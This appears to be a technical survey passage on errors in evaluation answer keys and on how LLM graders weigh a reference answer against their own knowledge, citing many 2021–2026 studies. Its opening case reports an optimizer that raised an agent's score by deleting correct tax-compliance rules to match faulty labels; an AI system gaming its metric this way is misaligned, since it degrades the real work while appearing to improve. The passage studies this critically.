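Errors in a key do more harm when a system learns from the scores. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review system in which a language-model optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Human reviewers had labelled clauses as violations or not. The software that loaded their decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

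One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the software had labelled it compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed mistake, the optimizer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions. This raised the agent's agreement with the labels but made it worse at its job.

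In a single evaluation, the bad label would have lowered the agent's score by one case. But an optimizer works from a list of failures, and bad labels make up a larger share of that list as the agent improves. If 4 of 100 labels are wrong and the agent judges all four of those cases correctly, all four are listed as failures.

| Cases the agent judges correctly | Real failures | False failures | False share of the list |
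|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| 90 | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 98 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

A perfect agent scores 96% here, and the optimizer can raise that score only by making the agent worse. The harm also extends beyond the four cases, because deleting a rule changes the agent's verdict on every contract the rule applies to.

The usual safeguards may not help. Wahi's system keeps a change only if the pass rate doesn't fall, but deleting a correct rule can raise the pass rate when the labels are wrong. The system also tracks scores on cases the optimizer never sees. If the same software loaded the labels for those cases, the deletion could look like an improvement on them too.

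Letting the judge overrule the labels whenever it disagreed would also have been unsafe, because an optimizer would then learn the judge's errors instead. On another task, one of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. The program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash.

Wahi's account can't show how common such failures are, because it is one practitioner's report on small test sets, nearly all run on private data with a single family of models. But the arithmetic in the table applies to any system that learns from a faulty standard, including a model trained on a grader's verdicts.

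### A procedure for checking a key

The easiest check is to look for contradictions within the records. A program or a language model can compare each label with the reviewer's comment, or each answer with its worked solution, without determining which is right. This would probably have exposed Wahi's bug before the optimizer ran.

Next, the evaluator answers every question without seeing the key, and the designer lists the conflicts, which are the questions where the evaluator's answer differs from the key's. The conflict formula implies that the key's errors are concentrated in these conflicts, so reviewers will find errors far faster there than by reading entries at random. If there are too many conflicts to review, reviewers can start with a random sample of them.

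Several models, preferably from different companies, are better than one because errors that the evaluator shares with the key never appear as conflicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, applied a simple version of this check to 73 multiple-choice exam questions. When at most one model's answer matched the key, the researchers checked the question against the original exam materials. They found and corrected two errors in the key. The other questions they checked were hard, depended on an image or referred to material that the models couldn't see.

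A designer with results from many models can also compare how strong and weak models do on each question. Models that do well overall should be more likely to succeed on a sound question than models that do poorly. If the pattern is reversed, something may be wrong with the question or its grading. Truong and colleagues found such a case in a safety test that asked for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

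Researchers used a statistic of this kind to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is realistic for a public benchmark but not for most private answer keys. It can also wrongly flag a sound question because it tests a different skill from the rest.

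Reviewers should also check some of the entries where the evaluator and the key agree. Suppose there are 873 of these, and a random sample of 100 contains no errors. The designer can then be 95% confident that the error rate across all 873 is below about 3%, which could still mean as many as 26 errors.

The reviewers who settle the conflicts shouldn't know which answer came from the key. They should also form their own view before reading anyone else's analysis, as the engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. In that audit, five people reviewed each flagged task and sent disagreements for further study. For facts that change, reviewers need a current source, and the safest way to find one is to search using only the question, as FactForm does. If the standard itself defines the right answer, as the refund limit does, the reviewers should ask whoever set it instead.

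The right correction depends on the cause of the conflict.

| What the reviewers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | Replace it |
| The list omits a correct answer | Add the answer |
| The question has several reasonable readings | Reword or remove it |
| The grader failed to recognise a match | Fix the grader and leave the key alone |
| The evaluator's own answer is wrong | Leave the key alone |
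| The reviewers can't tell | Exclude the item from the score and record why |

Reviewers need the option to mark an item uncertain because forcing them to decide would put guesses into the answer key. Zhai and colleagues kept their 689 uncertain items in a separate group and noted the expertise needed to resolve each one.

Checking a sample gives an estimate of how many errors the key contains, but leaves most of them uncorrected. If reviewers check 40 of 127 conflicts and find 9 wrong entries, there are probably about 20 more among the other 87. An estimate is enough for reporting a score, but if a model or an optimizer will learn from the key, reviewers should check every conflict.

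Someone other than the person who made a correction should check it, since repairs can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular multiple-choice test. MMLU-Pro's makers had used a language model to write extra wrong options, but some of these were implausible and others were correct. To guard against new faults, Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts propose repairs independently, and a third group then chose between the proposals or combined them.

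Correcting an answer key can also bias it towards the model that helped find the errors. Suppose a key has 30 errors and the model gives the same wrong answer on 10 of them. Reviewing the items where the model and the key disagree can fix the other 20, but the remaining 10 all favour this model. The corrected key is more accurate, though biased when comparing this model with others. Also reviewing disagreements between the key and models that make different mistakes can reveal some of the 10.

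Finally, the designer should regrade every response with the corrected key, including those that passed the first time, because a correction can turn a pass into a fail. Scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, so the designer should publish each score with the version of the key used. Even a modest number of corrections can change a ranking when the best models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

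## How language models act when the prompt contradicts what they learned

When a reference contradicts what a grader learned in training, the grader can follow either one. Most of what researchers know about which one models follow comes from question answering, where the model is given a passage and answers a question, rather than grading an answer against a reference.

### The basic experiment

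A researcher asks a model a question with nothing else in the prompt and records the answer as the model's belief. The researcher then picks a different answer, writes a passage that supports it, and asks the question again with the passage included. The model may keep its old answer, switch to the passage's answer, or give a third one.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their passages by swapping names. For the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, they took a sentence about the declaration of war on Germany and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

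M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and pₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substitute to 45 and something else to 25 has a ratio of 30/75, or 40%. The ratio ignores the other 25 answers, although a conflict can push a model into an answer that neither source supports.

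Researchers who don't first check what a model knows without the prompt can mistake ignorance for obedience. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models and found that the smaller ones almost never relied on memory when a prompt named the wrong author for a book. But many of these models couldn't name a single author correctly without the prompt, so they had no belief for it to contradict.

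### Stubborn or credulous?

In early experiments, models often gave the answer they had learned even when the prompt contradicted it. Longpre and colleagues trained Google's T5 models to answer questions from passages, then gave them passages in which a substitute had replaced the original answer. A model trained on general questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. One trained on news stories gave it even less often, and gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. On questions like those in their training, the memorization ratio (the share of original answers among responses that gave either the original or the substitute) rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

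Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result by using better passages. Swapping a name in a text leaves other details that still fit the old answer. In their example, the altered text says London is the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer, and kept only the passages that another model confirmed supported the false answer. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own supporting text, since the model didn't hold its original answer firmly.

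GPT-4 mostly answered from memory when given passages with swapped names. But when given two of the new passages, both contradicting its original answer, it kept that answer on only 9% of questions. It kept its answer 65% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50% of the time when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

If a test contains only false passages, a model that ignores every passage gets a perfect score. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also included cases in which the document was right and the model wrong. GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 90% of those cases. When its own answer was right and the document wrong, it still adopted the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for that year's Claude Opus.

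The size of the error in a document affected whether GPT-4o followed it. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It changed its answer to 30 or 45 mg when the document gave those figures, but stayed at 20 mg when the document said 300 mg.

So the studies disagreed mainly because they used different passages. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed that all 31 of their models followed the prompt more when a fluent passage elaborated the false claim. Wording unrelated to the evidence can matter even more. Switching between the question "What is the capital of Poland?" and the sentence opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often some models relied on memory by at least 80 percentage points.

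Models also adopt a false claim less often when they have already answered the question themselves. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence false claim followed by a question. GPT-5.5 adopted the claim 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99%. When the models had answered the question in an earlier turn, these rates fell to 84% and 85%. In that condition, GPT-5.5 gave up 95% of its answers about obscure subjects but only 71% of those about well-known ones. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had answered, in the same message as the claim, had almost no effect.

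### One contradiction in five tasks

In *Task Matters* (2025), the study with the Phobos example, Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze varied the task as well as the passage. They later extended the study to GPT-5.2.

The researchers began with questions that have two conflicting answers, each with a passage from an existing dataset. They asked the model several times, in different words, whether each answer was correct. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model accepted it every time and rejected the other. This reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect of a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. Because each model ends up with its own set of questions, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2, scores for different models aren't strictly comparable.

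The rejected answer and its passage served as the plausible contradiction. For the implausible one, GPT-4o rewrote a passage to contradict common knowledge or logic. For example, one question is about when a type of torpedo entered service. The dataset's passages date its use by the US Navy to the 1890s, but in the rewritten passage the navy adopted it in 1752, more than two decades before the United States existed.

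Each contradiction appeared in five tasks. For example, a model might believe that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, while the passage says that many work in IT, medicine and similar fields.

| Task | What the model should do | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and medicine |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage, in its own words if necessary | IT, medicine and similar fields |
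| Own knowledge only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Passage and own knowledge | Combine the two sources | Both answers |
| Two passages | Report what each passage supports | Both answers |

Contradictions barely affected extraction, but in the passage-only task, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with what the model had learned. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

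GPT-5.2 therefore sometimes relies on memory when it should use only the passage, and sometimes follows the passage when it should use only memory. A general instruction to trust the prompt more would reduce the first error and increase the second.

The full results for Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, have the same pattern. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Passage | Told to use only the passage | Told to ignore the passage |
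|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 87 | 77 |
| Plausible contradiction | 70 | 26 |
| Plausible contradiction with an explanation | 86 | 4 |
| Implausible contradiction | 42 | 48 |

More forceful instructions didn't solve the problem. The researchers compared "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" in two small models. The stronger wording raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46% to 49% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45% to 31%.

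Jeripity Venkata got much better results with a similar pair of instructions. All five models followed the false claim almost every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, but Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

The type of contradiction probably explains part of the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Jeripity Venkata's claims were single sentences with an answer drawn at random, and some were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. The plausible contradictions in *Task Matters* were passages from datasets in which both answers are acceptable, so GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to change its answer. It still failed to do what the prompt asked, and real answer keys contain more plausible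 errors than absurd ones.

### Repeating and explaining the passage

As the table above shows, adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right raised Qwen2.5-14B's passage-only score from 70% to 86%. It also lowered the model's score from 26% to 4% when the task was to ignore the passage. Explanations lowered this second score in all five open models the researchers tested.

Because an explanation makes a passage longer, the researchers also tried repeating the original passage until it was about the same length. Repetition improved passage-only answers at least as much as the explanations did, and harmed answers less when the model had to ignore the passage. Its drawback was clearest in tasks that required both answers, where the models made fewer errors overall but the remaining errors disproportionately favoured the answer that appeared more often.

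A designer could therefore repeat a reference to make a grader rely on it more, but the grader would rely more on the reference even if it were wrong. The grader would also rely more on a false claim that a candidate repeats throughout its response.

### The GPT-4o judge

*Task Matters* includes a small test of GPT-4o as an evaluator. GPT-4o graded free-text answers against a list of accepted ones, and two people labelled 50 of the same answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person.

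In one disagreement, the question was "Can you treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist?" and the accepted answer was "Yes". The candidate had read a deliberately absurd passage and repeated its advice, which included sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil. GPT-4o acknowledged that the response said most tooth pain could be treated at home, but marked it incorrect because the methods were dangerous.

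Under the grading prompt, GPT-4o was not supposed to fact-check and had to accept false details as long as the main answer was right. Its verdict was a mistake by that standard, although few people would want a medical chatbot graded the same way. GPT-4o also had some grounds to object, because the prompt ruled out additional information that would "reshape one's perception" of the main answer.

One case doesn't show how often a grader's beliefs affect its verdicts. With 50 examples, the gap between the two kappas is only about three or four verdicts, and the researchers don't report how many of GPT-4o's disagreements with people came from its beliefs.

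### What decides the outcome inside a model

Most of these studies found that models give up weak beliefs more easily than strong ones. In ClashEval, each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its original answer made it 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document. Strong beliefs are also more often right, and Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false claims in Jeripity Venkata's study more often when its own answer was wrong (83% of the time) than when it was right (57%).

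Wu and colleagues improved GPT-4o's answers by comparing its confidence with and without a supplied document. They adjusted for its tendency to be more confident with a document, then kept the answer that ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but the rate of keeping a wrong answer when the document was correct also rose, from 2% to 8.5%.

Training also affects how much a model relies on memory rather than the prompt. Longpre and colleagues found that models relied more on memory if the passages they saw in training were often irrelevant, since learning to use such passages helps a model little. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes the reverse effect, where informative context during training shifts a model from storing knowledge towards reading it from the prompt. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant has no consistent effect. In Fouilhé and colleagues'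 tests, it reduced reliance on memory by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models.

Other researchers have looked in the model's internal calculations for the choice between the prompt's answer and the learned one. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each updating a long list of numbers called activations. Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's activations into a provisional answer and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

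Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Earlier work identified some that seemed to specialise in either the prompt or memory. But Fouilhé and colleagues recount that some heads switch roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly, so turning off a supposed "memory head" isn't a dependable way to make a model follow its prompt.

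Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a simpler way to control the choice. They ran a model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", both alone and after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. At the layer where the two sets of activations differed most in direction, they subtracted the average with the statement from the average without it. This gives a vector v, and they then changed the activations h during new conflicts:

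h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards memory and a negative α pushes it towards the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, pushing towards memory raised the share of answers based on memory from 33% to 81%, while pushing towards the prompt raised the share based on the prompt from 53% to 65%. The same vector also helped models use retrieved documents, long conversation histories and written instructions. This suggests that one general preference for information in the prompt may affect all these tasks.

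Showing that a model can be pushed this way doesn't prove that it chooses this way when left alone. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested this by varying how authoritative a claim sounded. Qwen2.5-7B accepted claims such as "grass is purple" in 90% of cases when the prompt stated them as definite, but in only 14% when it called them unverified rumours. The researchers then found the activations that differed between authoritative and doubtful wording, and swapped only those between matching prompts. The swaps reproduced 68% of the difference in behaviour in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model, while random swaps did almost nothing. The models therefore use information about how authoritative a claim sounds when they choose.

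Naming a credible source, citing evidence or mentioning a consensus also made Qwen more likely to accept a claim, but changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference. These effects are fragile. In a test about countries and states, adding a few redundant statements to the prompt shrank the effect of authority from 45–49 points to 7–12. The internal pattern was also fairly specific to its task. When Shih and colleagues applied the direction found with colour questions to questions about materials, the swaps closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for a direction found with the materials questions.

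### From passages to reference answers

A grader compares a candidate answer with a reference, which looks more like extraction than like answering a question, and contradictions hardly affected extraction. Yet Lee and colleagues' grader rejected "Lando Norris" when the reference was also "Lando Norris". A model may draw on its own beliefs when asked whether an answer is "correct", but not when asked to copy a sentence.

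A grader's prompt contains a candidate answer as well as the reference answer. If the candidate answer matches the grader's own belief, the prompt supports both sides, as in the experiment where GPT-4 kept its belief 65% of the time. If it matches the reference instead, the prompt contains the disputed claim twice. Based on the question-answering results, a grader should override the reference more often when the candidate answer matches its belief. Only tests with real grading prompts, such as those that swap the reference answer, can confirm this.

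Two common design choices could also change how much a grader follows the reference. If the key includes worked solutions, a fluent solution to a wrong answer may persuade the grader more than the wrong answer alone. A grader that solves the problem in an earlier turn, before it sees the reference, may follow the reference less, as GPT-5.5 did after committing to an answer. Following it less would do harm when the reference defines the correct verdict.

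If rewording a question can change a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points, a rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of the rate with another, even for the same model. The studies of internal activations also used small open models, while many evaluators are much larger.

The evidence is weakest for rubrics and policies, because nearly all of these experiments concern facts. Lou and colleagues improved models' scores on instruction-following tests, but those tests measure whether a model can carry out ordinary instructions. A monitor that rates a refund rule as unfair may interpret the rule correctly and still be less likely to apply it.

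## Testing whether a grader follows a reference answer it disbelieves

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues tested how graders treat a reference answer they believe is false. Their swapped-reference test needs only a list of questions, an answer key and a grader, so designers can repeat it with their own material.

### Four pairings of reference and candidate

One question asks how many UC schools (University of California campuses) there are in the United States. The original reference answer is 10, and the swapped one is 126. GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers, one giving each number. The grader sees each reference with each candidate and should judge only whether they match.

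| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Correct |
| 10 | 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 | 10 | Incorrect |
| 126 | 126 | Correct |

The rows with the original reference check that the grader can do the task at all. With the swapped reference, a grader that believes the number is 10 can give the right verdict only by disregarding that belief. Lee and colleagues measure how much accuracy this costs:

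gap = ½[A(rₒ, cₒ) + A(rₒ, cₛ)] − ½[A(rₛ, cₒ) + A(rₛ, cₛ)]

A is the percentage of correct verdicts for a pairing of reference r and candidate c, and the subscripts stand for "original" and "swapped". GPT-4.1's accuracies on NQ-Open's general questions were 98.7%, 97.8%, 91.8% and 50.3%, in the order of the table. It averaged 98.3% with the original references and 71.1% with the swapped ones, a gap of 27.2 points. A grader that knew every answer and ignored the reference would have a gap of 100 points.

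The size of the gap depends on what replaces the original answer, so Lee and colleagues used several kinds of swap. A random swap puts in an unrelated answer, such as 126. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland is made of. The researchers kept these swaps only if none of their thirteen judges accepted them as correct. A popularity swap replaces one person with another who is either famous or obscure, such as Dwayne Johnson for John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man. An evaluator-knowledge swap uses the judge's own answer where it differs from the original answer, such as GPT-4o's "secularism" for "separationism".

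The test used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, SciQ and PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and 452 from FreshQA, whose questions are labeled by how quickly their answers change. The candidate answers weren't perfectly matched, because GPT-4o was told to write two to five sentences for an original answer but only one for a swapped answer. This probably matters little, since most judges graded both kinds almost perfectly when they had the original reference.

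### Results for thirteen judges

With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open, while the version that reasons before answering lost fewer than 8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, with random or plausible swaps.

The next table covers random swaps on SciQ. The middle columns show the percentage of correct verdicts when the reference is false, and the last column shows the gap.

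| Judge | Rejects the true answer | Passes the answer that matches | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88 | 26 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 30 | 60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 18 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68 | 23 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23 | 47 | 57 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 91 | 18 | 44 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 84 | 15 | 49 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 24 | 93 | 40 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 75 | 94 | 15 |
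| GPT-4o | 86 | 14 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 32 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 99 | 2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness "persists across swap types, swap targets, and model scale". The table supports this for models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen-2.5-72B lost more points than the 7B model in its family, and GPT-4o did no better than Llama-3.1-8B. But the table doesn't support the broader claim that the problem remains despite greater capability. The larger Qwen reasoning model lost 15 points where the smaller one lost 40, and GPT-5 lost 2. Size seems to help judges that reason before answering. The evidence is limited, since it comes from two sizes of Qwen and one frontier model, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning.

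The gap also combines two mistakes, rejecting answers that match a false reference and accepting true answers that contradict it. A judge that followed its own beliefs would score near zero in both middle columns, and only Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B come close to that. GPT-4o rejected the true answer 86% of the time, as the false reference required, but also rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference. It behaved as if an answer had to be both true and in agreement with the reference. The small reasoning model passed most answers that were either true or in agreement with the reference. If many of the reference answers were disputed, a grader like GPT-4o would lower everyone's scores, and one like the small reasoning model would raise them.

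The question-answering studies suggested that graders override the reference more often when the candidate's answer supports their own belief than when it repeats the reference. GPT-5 and both reasoning versions of Qwen follow this pattern, but GPT-4o and most of the other models show the reverse. A designer who tests only one of the two pairings could therefore miss nearly all of a judge's errors.

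None of this shows how often a grader will override an ordinary reference answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash on ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google. The judge made one mistake, when it ignored the reference in favour of its own knowledge. One error in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 graded 4,160 responses and agreed on 98.2% of them. A manual review of the disagreements found that Gemini occasionally drew on outside knowledge. Overrides thus seem to be a small share of all verdicts, but neither study separately counts the cases where the grader's belief conflicts with the reference, so the override rate in those cases could still be high.

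### Is the judge's own belief the cause?

A judge might fail the test for reasons other than its beliefs, such as confusion over an odd-looking prompt. Lee and colleagues have several pieces of evidence that beliefs are responsible. For example, the gap nearly vanished when the swapped reference was the judge's own answer, so changing the reference doesn't by itself cause the gap.

This result is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers could make such a swap only where the judge disagreed with the original reference, so on these questions the original reference conflicts with the judge's belief. A judge that overrode every reference it disbelieved would do worse with the original, giving a negative gap. A gap near zero suggests that the judges held these particular beliefs weakly, which is plausible because some of their answers differ only slightly from the key's.

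Judges also lost more accuracy when the false reference named a celebrity than when it named someone obscure. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a model's many associations with a famous person, which make it more confident that the answer is wrong. Almost any model has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to contradict a reference that names him as the Elephant Man, but it may have none about Jeong Ji-u, whom the researchers substituted as the father of the Malaysian politician Ramkarpal Singh.

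Gaps were also small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change. Models may hold weaker beliefs about changing facts, which would fit the finding from question answering that models give up weak beliefs more easily. But a judge that knows a fact can change, such as who holds an office, also has good reason to think the reference answer is more up to date than its training data. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

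The judges' written reasoning provides the most direct evidence. The researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly when told to reason first. In all 50, it appealed to facts that contradicted the reference, much as it did with Mowgli's main enemy. The researchers picked only cases with this error, so the 50 cases explain these failures but don't show how common they are.

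If beliefs are the cause, a judge with no belief of its own should readily follow a false reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in effect tests this on AI agents that use software tools. An agent booking a rental car, for example, has to supply the chosen vehicle's ID number, and a judge checks whether the number is right. No model could have learned that number in training. Another model read the full record of the conversation and wrote a reference stating the expected value. The researchers then replaced that value with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged.

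The reference swap was tested on four judges, including Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, the cheap classifier from the cascade experiments. On two benchmarks, it lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58. It even overturned many verdicts that a judge had got right without a reference.

Results differed on the third benchmark, where a simple rule generated the wrong values. Without a reference, the judges accepted at most 11% of these values. A reference naming one raised its acceptance by no more than 20 percentage points, but lowered acceptance of the correct value by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges. Like GPT-4o on SciQ, these three judges tended to reject both candidates when the reference looked wrong.

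So *Judges Follow the Reference*, despite its title, is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results. Judges often follow a false reference when nothing they know or see counts against it. But the comparison is loose, because the studies used different judges, prompts and tasks, and Ma and colleagues tested no frontier model.

### What prompting changed

Lee and colleagues tried four prompts to get GPT-4o to follow the reference. The "direct" prompt told it to grade only by the reference and not to let outside knowledge or personal beliefs override it. Another added worked examples, including ones that accept a false reference for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and the last took a majority vote over several step-by-step attempts. Each cell gives the gap for random swaps, then for plausible ones, rounded to whole points.

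| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37 / 13 | 49 / 22 | 27 / 11 | 33 / 8 |
| Direct | 23 / 11 | 34 / 20 | 19 / 10 | 22 / 7 |
| Worked examples | 33 / 16 | 49 / 27 | 26 / 12 | 28 / 9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 / 8 | 66 / 18 | 16 / 2 | 35 / 2 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 43 / 7 | 65 / 12 | 17 / 2 | 40 / 2 |

The direct prompt was the only one that narrowed the gap in every column. It removed between 30% and 40% of the gap for random swaps, but at most 14% for plausible ones. The worked examples slightly widened every plausible-swap gap, even though they showed the grader what to do.

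Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets. With random swaps, it narrowed the gap on PopQA but widened it on the other three, including SciQ, where the gap rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues think that reasoning makes a judge rely more on its beliefs when the conflict is large. Reasoning step by step can lead GPT-4o to identify an absurd reference as wrong and grade by its own beliefs instead. A plausible error is less obvious, and reasoning may keep the grading focused on comparing the answer with the reference.

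The reasoning models may have done better because they learned to reason through further training, while GPT-4o was only following an instruction to write down a few steps. Whatever the reason, a designer shouldn't assume that adding "think step by step" to an older judge's prompt will have the same effect as switching to a reasoning model.

The standard template wasn't especially bad. With an older grading prompt from 2023, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones. The random-swap gap on these questions therefore ranged from 34 to 74 points depending only on the prompt's wording. The prompting experiments used only GPT-4o, so they don't show whether a direct instruction would remove the few errors GPT-5 still makes.

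### Is it wrong to reject an absurd reference?

Someone who found "126" listed as the number of University of California campuses would probably assume the file was corrupt. A grader that suspects the same is right about the data, so it's unclear whether the test should penalise it.

If the reference answer defines what counts as correct, a grader fails when it rejects a matching answer, even if the reference is absurd. A team may deliberately fill a key with false answers to test whether a model answers from the documents it receives or from memory. That team needs a grader that passes a matching answer such as "126". Lee and colleagues grade by this rule and acknowledge that their swapped reference answers can look implausible. They reply that plausibility doesn't matter because they instruct the judge to compare the answer with the reference.

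The reply is stronger for the direct prompt than for the standard one. The standard template describes a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it. This suggests that the grader should match answers to the reference, but the template never mentions false references. Some of the errors that disappeared under the direct prompt may have come from reasonable doubt about the task, though the prompt's emphatic wording could also explain the improvement. The 34-point gap that remained on SciQ is much harder to excuse, because GPT-4o was disregarding an explicit instruction.

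If the standard is evidential, an absurd entry is poor evidence and the grader is right to discount it, just as a diner is right to discount a friend's calculation that one share is larger than the whole bill. When the reference is 126, the grader should then pass the candidate that answers 10 and fail the one that answers 126, which is the opposite of what the test counts as correct.

GPT-4o didn't do this either. Since the verdicts reverse, a judge that scores 49.8% with false references under one purpose can score at most 50.2% under the other. So GPT-4o wasn't competently checking facts while being scored on following the reference. It usually failed both candidate answers, which is right half the time under either purpose. Failing both would make some sense if GPT-4o was treating the question as void, but the template had no grade for that, so we can't tell whether it was.

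Plausible swaps avoid most of this trouble and are closer to the errors in real answer keys, so the plausible-swap gap is the better choice for a designer who wants a single figure from the existing test. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was still 22 points with plausible swaps, so the absurdity of the random swaps explains only part of its poor performance.

### Telling obedience from judgment

A grader that passes the swapped-reference test may understand that the key is final, or it may believe whatever it reads. To find out which, the designer can run the same items under two instructions. The first asks whether the candidate matches the key. A good model for it is a grading prompt in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which describes the reference as authoritative and forbids the grader to solve the problem or question the reference. The second says that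 the key may contain errors and asks whether the candidate is true. For every false reference, the right verdict changes with the instruction, so the designer should give credit only when the grader gets both verdicts right. A grader that always defers to the key or always overrides it scores zero on this measure.

Some evidence suggests that newer judges can respond to such a change. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether an answer cites a technical internet standard that is still in force. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited document and a newer one. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. The researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed the old document as in force for 24 of the wrong citations, and varied how they presented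 the record. The table shows how many of those 24 wrong citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record, no caveat | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

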